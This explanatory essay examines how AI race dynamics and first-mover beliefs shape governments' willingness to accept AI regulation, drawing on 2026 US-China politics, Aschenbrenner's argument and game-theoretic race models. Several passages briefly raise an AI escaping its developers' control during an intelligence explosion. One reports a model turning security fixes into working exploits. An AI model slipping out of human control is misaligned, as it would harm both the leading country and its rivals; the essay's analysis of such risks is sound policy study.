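# How Race Dynamics and First-Mover Beliefs Affect Willingness to Accept AI Regulation

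## What first-mover beliefs are and why they bear on regulation

A first-mover belief is the belief that whoever builds very powerful AI first will gain a large and lasting advantage over everyone else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The belief bears on regulation because safety rules often slow developers down, and a government that fears coming second will ask whether any such rule helps its rival. Fear on one side also increases fear on the other. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" when each side speeds up, or cuts safety work, because it expects the other to do so.

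On 16 September 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives took opposing views on restricting AI at a conference in Washington. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted companies to pause work on their most advanced systems while Congress created an agency to oversee them. He wanted the United States to seek an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" at the same time. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow suit.

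Guthrie objected in that remark that China would gain; he did not claim that the systems were safe. His objection addressed only half of Casar's proposal, since the treaty would bind China too. The two men disagree about whether the United States should stop first. Casar wants it to stop and then negotiate. He argues that acting first shows Beijing that Washington is serious, and that an American pause would also slow Chinese developers because they train their models on American ones. Guthrie expects China to keep going if the United States stops.

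### What the rules would limit

Most of the disputed rules concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that for at least a decade developers have improved performance by using more data and compute. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI therefore tends to start by restricting the rival's supply of chips.

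The largest first-mover claims concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They also describe how AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence if AI systems took over the work of designing better AI systems.

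The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second meaning. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* printed in full, gives the new term the same scope as the old one, so an American official who speaks of "SI" may mean any kind of AI.

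### Five premises

Getting from "it matters who is first" to "we must refuse this rule" takes more steps than a speech usually shows. There are five premises:

1. The prize is large.
2. The prize lasts.
3. The rival is close.
4. The limit costs speed.
5. The rival will not accept the same limit.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists what the first country might gain: influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. It cites estimates of AI's worldwide economic value as high as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. Even with a total that large, a country's incentive to race depends on the prize gap, the difference between what it expects from coming first and what it expects from coming second. A country that expects to buy or copy the technology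 a year later, and to grow nearly as rich from it, has little reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) rates the winner's advantage from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. Trump's slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, corresponds to the top of that scale.

First-mover beliefs also assume that the winner's advantage will last despite rivals' efforts to catch up. In the strongest version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. According to Transformer, this idea became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, together with the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly. Rendall and colleagues cite several skeptics. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect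 a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead.

A rival counts as close if the delay caused by a rule could let it overtake the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, so a rule that delays American developers by a year raises quite different worries from one that delays them by two weeks. American speakers sometimes claim a large lead while resisting rules as if the race were close. On 26 September 2026 Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI because the United States was leading China "by a lot", but a country that really leads by a lot can give up some of its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this point in 2024 to argue for racing. Rendall and colleagues recount that he wanted a healthy lead partly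 so that the United States could "cash in" parts of it to get safety right.

Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and Transformer points out that the government's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. This is good evidence against the idea that the US and Chinese governments are racing toward the same goal, but how far behind Chinese companies are doesn't depend on what Beijing wants.

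A limit on AI developers may barely slow them, or may slow their rivals too, though speakers often take the loss of speed for granted. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reported. Yet the order's main demand on developers was expected to be a voluntary framework for letting the government view models before release. ChinaTalk argues that what matters is speed relative to the rival, and that Chinese developers gain a good deal by following close behind American ones and learning from their models and proven methods. It estimates that without that help they would trail by 13 to 14 months. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would lose roughly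 six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. By contrast, ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute to use up a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

Guthrie relied on the last premise. So did David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, when he said in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Seth Center, who led the US delegation at AI talks with China in 2024, gives this view some support. He told an interviewer in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese delegation had sought geopolitical advantage, and that Beijing might treat an American slowdown as a chance to keep promoting its own models around the world. He also saw Chinese researchers taking the risks more seriously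 than before, and Chinese leaders speaking of them a little more openly. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China's refusal of a limit that Americans have drafted is little evidence that it would refuse every limit.

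The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the prize is small or soon fades, coming second is bearable. If the rival is far behind, the leader can slow down and still stay ahead, and if the limit doesn't slow development, accepting it causes no delay. If the rival accepts the same limit, the two can slow down together. So for any refusal of a safety rule, from the hydrogen bomb to the quarrels of late 2026, the question is which premise it depends on. Even someone who grants all five must still weigh the limit's strategic disadvantage against the danger it would reduce.

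### Relative gains and the security dilemma

A company can accept a deal that makes it richer even if its competitor gains more, but states often cannot, because no higher authority will protect the weaker one and because wealth and technology can turn into military power. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. An agreement that made both countries safer but narrowed the leader's margin might look to the leader like a loss. Trump expressed this view when he rejected cooperation with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

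The security dilemma makes matters worse. When one state strengthens itself to feel safer, its rival cannot be sure of the motive, feels less safe, and strengthens itself in turn, so neither ends up more secure. Abraham and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 account, note that the dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive capabilities look alike. AI fits that description well, because a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way one counts planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how strong the other has become.

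Even a proposal to slow down can trigger the dilemma. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In the same essay he urged the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". To an American reader the chip restrictions look defensive, a way to slow down without being overtaken, but in Beijing they looked like the proposal's main purpose. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and that *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A few days later, in the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI 'slow down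 vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) cited Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate meant to contain China. State media have their own reasons for printing this, but the reading had some basis, since Amodei had asked for measures to keep China behind.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how such exchanges can escalate. As Washington tightens its technology controls, a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, and each side's response gives the other a reason to respond again.

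### Limits that bind one side, both sides, or hardly at all

A unilateral limit is a restriction that one side accepts whatever its rivals do. Casar's pause would be unilateral until China signed an agreement, and the five premises apply to it in full. A reciprocal limit binds one side only while its rivals accept and keep the same limit. It addresses the fear that the rival will not go along, provided that each side can verify that the other is keeping the limit.

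A state can reject a limit on AI, even one that would also bind its rivals. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Since international rules could bind China as well, China's unwillingness to accept limits cannot fully explain such a refusal. There must be another reason, such as doubt that China would keep its word or a leading state's reluctance to freeze a race it is winning.

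Other limits slow development little or not at all, and a government can accept them while holding every other premise. In December 2026, companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety, and said they would aim to have board committees review their compliance; CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates. These commitments don't require a company to train a smaller model or to wait. However, limits that slow development are easily confused with limits that don't. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, and a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". That slogan doesn't establish how much time such tests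 take, which is a question of fact.

### Sincere beliefs and useful arguments

Some people hold the first-mover belief sincerely and would give up money or convenience for it. Others use the race as an argument because it helps them win contracts, subsidies or lighter rules. Transformer finds both kinds in Washington. In one of its examples, from 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. An official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), observes that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit from it directly. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms.

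Having an interest in a belief does not prove that the belief is insincere. Soon after publishing his case for racing, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bets on chips, energy and data centres, but he might also have done this because he believed his own essay. People who call for slowing down are suspected of self-interest too. Sacks said that Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established firm from newer rivals. A single decision can also have several explanations. When Trump postponed the order in May, he gave the lead over China as his reason, but some of the people who spoke anonymously for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

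Whether lobbyists believe their own warnings about China may make no difference to whether a rule passes, because a legislator persuaded by those warnings will vote against the bill either way. Foreign governments cannot see motives either. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues fear the same effect on a larger scale, in which a China that is not racing now may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

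The difference in motive shows when one of the premises changes. Someone who sincerely objects that China will not accept the same limit has reason to reconsider if China accepts it in a treaty and inspectors can check compliance. A company that used the objection to escape regulation would dislike the treaty as much as the original rule, and would need a new argument against it.

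## Would a short lead in AI bring lasting dominance?

People who believe in a first-mover advantage usually assume that it would last. The best-known argument for this is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months in AI could be enough to dominate every rival militarily. If he is right, a rule that delays the leader by a few months could let a rival become dominant instead. Otherwise, the leader can use some of its lead to work on safety without running that risk.

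The essay combines two older ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The second idea is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts this definition and treats such an advantage as the finishing line of an AI race. A country could have the best AI, the fastest-growing economy and the best drones and still fall well short of Bostrom's threshold.

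### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument for lasting dominance starts with automating AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expected that by the end of 2027 AI systems could match the best human AI researchers, whose work requires little more than a computer. A company could then run as many copies as its chips allowed. He estimated about 100 million, soon working at ten or more times human speed, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company in 2024.

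Progress would then speed up. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms had been making AI training about three times more efficient every year. If automated researchers did ten years of that work in one, efficiency would rise 100,000-fold. He assumed only a tenfold speedup from a million times more research effort because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He also used a rough calculation to answer the objection that good ideas get harder to find. Over four years, algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient, while research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would let the company run about 100 times more automated research, which is more than the next hundredfold gain would need, so progress could sustain itself.

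Finally, the leader would use its AI to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and the chapter *the free world must prevail* illustrates the effect with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage, and that if the intelligence explosion was fast, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

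The claim about months needs more support than the claim about years. If a century of military progress happens in a decade, a lead of two or three years equals the 20 or 30 years that separated the two armies in Iraq. A lead of three months equals only two and a half years of ordinary progress, or somewhat more, and an army that far out of date is far from helpless. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could bring dominance relies on what the first superintelligent systems might do before anyone builds new arsenals, such as shutting down enemy forces by hacking, directing small swarms of drones against a country's leaders, or designing biological weapons.

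He used the same reasoning to dismiss hopes for a safety treaty as "fanciful," because if a few months decide everything, a state could gain enormously by secretly breaking the treaty, and every other state knows it. He proposed that the United States first secure a lead of about two years, then offer China a deal once China could see that it had lost. The more decisive a short lead is, the harder it is to agree on limits, so a government that overestimates the value of a short lead will give up on agreements that could have worked.

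### Nuclear retaliation

China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, and a country that can retaliate with them is hard to dominate even if its conventional forces are outdated. The country leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all of those weapons before launch or shoot down nearly all of the missiles afterwards. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do both, using better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

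All of this is speculation about weapons that don't exist. His real-world example of missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles. The defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 per cent could have destroyed three cities. A leader would also have to risk its own cities on a disarming attack that it could never rehearse against the real enemy. Meanwhile, the threatened state could hide its weapons better or build more.

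Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the threat to nuclear deterrence seriously, but they see it as a reason not to race. They cite a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn to argue that a state could undermine deterrence merely by appearing able to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. A rival that believed its missiles were vulnerable would keep them closer to launch and react to more ambiguous warnings. The state leading in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never became able to win one.

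Rivals might also attack before the leader was ready. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. If a lead provokes an attack on the leader's data centres, it may not last long enough to bring dominance.

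### How followers catch up

Even a very powerful AI system may give no decisive advantage over a rival whose system is almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a hypothetical scale of AI capability, on which a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate, the leader therefore has to open a wide gap and keep it open while the follower tries to catch up.

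The follower can catch up by training its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, which needs only ordinary paid access. It can also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which a company at the highest level can repel a top-priority operation by a well-equipped state. AI companies generally rate at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring them to level four. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that poor security made it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and his forecast of a long American lead depended on companies securing their secrets.

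However, a follower that stole the leader's model would still have fewer chips to run it on. Aschenbrenner's 100 million AI researchers require tens of millions of chips. A follower with a tenth as many chips could run a tenth as many copies, so it would fall behind again even if it started with the same model. Bauschard reports estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions of a data centre vary.

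Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask how much capability such an advantage in compute can buy. They compare a leader whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 year after year. They measure the two models by their loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. A standard formula relates loss (L) to the amount of computation used in training (C):

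L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can remove the 1.7. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much computation cuts the rest by only about 30 per cent. Both developers also benefit from general progress. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as it did the year before, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective.

With these numbers, the gap in loss between the two models widens for a little over three years. It peaks at about 0.20, when the leader spends about $70,000 to the other's $1,000. After ten years the leader spends about $336 million, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09. By then both models are close to the floor, so the extra money can reduce the loss only slightly.

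This is a good argument against expecting money alone to secure a lasting lead, but it applies less well to war. The model assumes that the meek developer gets every new algorithm at once and for free, which would not happen if the leader kept its methods secret. The formula also describes systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. They also warn that a tiny difference can decide who wins a contest, as in a footrace. That warning applies to war, which is also a contest. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost about the same to use, the cheap ones quickly drew closer to the best, but among models of a fixed size the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

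### How large the lead was in late 2026

Most public measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. This is a rough way to measure the gap between the United States and China, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. His analysis, summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, uses a fixed version of an index of test scores. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached 337. The lag was 64 days when Kimi was released. A lag measured this way grows every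 day until the follower's next release, so it depends partly on when it is measured.

Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured as the time human experts take. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models, and that many people who can download the best of these models cannot run them, since one leading Chinese model calls for 64 or more specialised chips.

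Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare models for public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months for China as a whole lies between the two ranges.

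These figures don't measure military power or cover models that companies haven't released. A model that trails the leader can also still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

### From better models to stronger armies

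A government still has to turn a better model into a stronger army. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed military power, and concluded in 2023 that states were unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite their work, explain that on this view military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help make them. Bauschard points out that someone also has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move everything to the battlefield.

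Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would solve robotics and that robots would then build more robots. But he allowed in *Situational Awareness* that robotics might cause "a few years of delay", and a follower only months behind would have its own superintelligence before that delay ended. His forecast of industrial growth doesn't show that a short lead would bring lasting dominance either. He thought the economy might double several times a year. If it doubled every six months, a four-month lead would give the leader about 1.6 times the output it would otherwise have had. That is a large advantage, but it could disappear if the follower started with more factories. Aschenbrenner himself noted that in ten years China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

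So over a few months, the case for dominance depends almost entirely on software, and above all on hacking. Diffusion is a weaker objection to hacking, because an attack over the internet doesn't require building factories. But to achieve dominance, the attack would still have to disable missile forces, and their owners have strong reasons to keep them off the internet.

### Whether the winner would control what it built

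AI gives a country a decisive strategic advantage only if the country controls it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would put that control at risk. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives, so they learn less about how to keep it safe. A race also draws people and chips away from safety work. If the AI escapes control, no country has won, and the disaster could harm the leading country as well as its rivals.

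Aschenbrenner feared much the same thing. He wrote that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would probably rush through the intelligence explosion, and that even if it narrowly won, the victory would likely be "pyrrhic". This is why he wanted a lead of two years. Politicians who use his essay to argue that every month counts tend to leave this part out.

### What a faster pace would do to a lead

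Measuring the lead in months assumes that a month brings about the same amount of progress from one year to the next. If AI takes over AI research, progress will speed up, and a lead of the same length will mean a larger difference in capability. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the point to technology in general and argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of progress in a decade.

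AI is already speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. At that pace, a three-month lead equals about five months of ordinary progress. At the tenfold pace that Aschenbrenner expected, it would equal two and a half years.

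In the update, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Aschenbrenner predicted similar timing when far fewer people took it seriously.

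The forecasts deserve attention, but they are unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November. METR's report did the most to change their minds, but METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

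Even if the forecasts prove right, the follower may stay close. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. If the follower goes through the same explosion three months later, the leader's advantage is very large at first but shrinks as its own progress slows. *Situational Awareness* presents the lead as protection, but to make so short a lead last, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower by sabotage, threats or war. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the explosion soon, want companies to pause or pace development and governments to reach an international agreement.

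The evidence for the early steps of Aschenbrenner's argument is now fairly strong. AI is speeding up AI research, American companies are three to ten months ahead, and each of those months is becoming more valuable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's May 2026 check of the essay's dated predictions, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. How far the acceleration will go is uncertain, and a tenfold speed-up remains a forecast. The military conclusion is conjecture, because nobody has shown that a few months' lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent, that a government could exploit it before rivals copied or stole the technology, or that the government would still control its AI by then. A state has good reason to fear falling several years behind, but the evidence gives it much less reason to treat a delay of a few weeks as a threat to its survival.

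## Game models of when a state chooses speed over safety

A government can use the length of its lead to judge what it might lose by slowing down. To decide whether to slow down, it also has to consider how dangerous the technology is and what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, combines these considerations. A game model lists the players, the options open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of options. Modellers then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

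Game models help researchers work out which beliefs lead to a race and how much danger a state with those beliefs would accept. They can't predict what the United States or China will do, because nobody has measured the payoffs of building superintelligence.

### The RAND model

In a RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets a payoff A, while the other gets B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

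Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and what it gains by winning is the prize gap, A − B. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. When c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Each then prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, and otherwise prefers to race.

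In this model, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, however large c is. The model assumes that both countries bear c in full once either speeds up, so holding back makes nobody safer and lowers the chance of coming first. That assumption is strong, because holding back might make it less likely that a reckless system arrives first.

### A worked example

A small change to the model allows for this. Let first place be worth 10 and second place 2, in any unit. Equal effort gives even odds, and a lone accelerator wins 80 per cent of the time. AI built by an accelerating state carries an expected cost d to both states, and AI built by a cautious state carries none. An expected cost combines likelihood and harm, so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 50 counts as 5. One state's payoffs are then:

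| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 3.6 − 0.8d |
| Accelerate | 8.4 − 0.8d | 6 − d |

If both states hold back, each has an equal chance of coming first, worth 10, or second, worth 2, so each expects 6. If only one accelerates, its chance of coming first rises to 80 per cent and its expected payoff to 8.4, before subtracting the expected harm from its risky system. Both states lose d if that system comes first, so each bears an expected loss of 0.8d.

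Against a cautious rival, accelerating gains a state 2.4 and adds 0.8d of danger, so it is worthwhile only if d is below 3. Against a racing rival, accelerating gains the same 2.4 but adds only 0.2d, because a risky system was already likely to come first, so it is worthwhile as long as d is below 12. When d is below 3, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When d is between 3 and 12, each state does better by holding back only if the other does too, which makes it an assurance game. Above 12, each state does better by holding back even if the other races.

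In the middle range, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. It does better by holding back too if it puts that probability above 4/d − 1/3, where d is the danger. The threshold is two-thirds when d is 4 and one-sixth when d is 8. A government convinced that China will never accept a limit puts the probability at zero, so it would hold back only if d were above 12. Inspections can raise a state's confidence that its rival will hold back, and a good chance of catching a cheat also makes cheating less attractive.

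If the value of second place rises from 2 to 6, the prize gap falls from 8 to 4, and both thresholds halve, to 1.5 and 6. Two governments that agree on the danger, say d = 8, can therefore disagree about a unilateral limit. The one that sees a gap of 8 will race if its rival races, and the one that sees a gap of 4 will stop whatever its rival does. A government's choice thus depends heavily on whether it believes a short lead brings lasting dominance. If it expects the loser to be dominated permanently, it will value second place at near zero or below, and will tolerate a great deal of danger to avoid it.

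Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger grows with the prize. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. They conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In the worked example, though, doubling both the danger and the prize gap changes nothing, because the thresholds are always 0.375 and 1.5 times the gap. Their conclusion therefore requires the danger to be large relative to the gap. That is plausible if the danger includes extinction, but it is a judgement about AI that can't be derived from game theory.

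### Choosing again every year

Governments can revise their choice between speed and safety, so the race can be modeled as a repeated game. In many repeated games, players cooperate because cheating brings retaliation in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI fits this pattern badly, because the game ends when somebody builds it. In their repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the two countries collect payoffs from ordinary AI until it does.

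Suppose that accelerating alone would bring a gain of 2.4 when AGI arrives and a loss of 1, for a net gain of 1.4, and that countries stick to one pace until then. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as its payoff per round before AGI arrives is about 0.16 higher than that of accelerating alone. With a 50 per cent chance, the payoff has to be 1.4 higher, about nine times as much. Forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner, such as those the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, can therefore make restraint harder to sustain even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. Restraint also may not have the higher payoff in the meantime, since a country that accelerates may get better commercial products sooner. The threat of retaliation can still sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the interim payoffs are better when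 both countries hold back than when both race.

### How much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can choose any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus their "enmity" to the losers, while disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

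Capabilities are random, and the wider their range, the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
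| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so it has less to lose by taking a risk that might put it ahead.

Information can raise the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows nothing has no reason to think it is behind, but one that knows it is weak can win only by dropping precautions. When all teams have full information, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 permits a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead because it would leave more room for safety.

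Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

### What rival states know about each other

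*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that the advice to keep capabilities secret depends on the earlier model's unrealistic assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, the paper's model gives the weaker of two states some chance of winning. The paper calls a race "decisive" when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

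Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners. When public information reveals that two states are far apart, they compete less, since the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one can be careful and still expect to win, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In the main simulation, with high enmity, public information makes the race safer until decisiveness reaches 6 on the model's scale, and more dangerous after that. Secrecy is therefore safer only when a race is both hostile and highly decisive.

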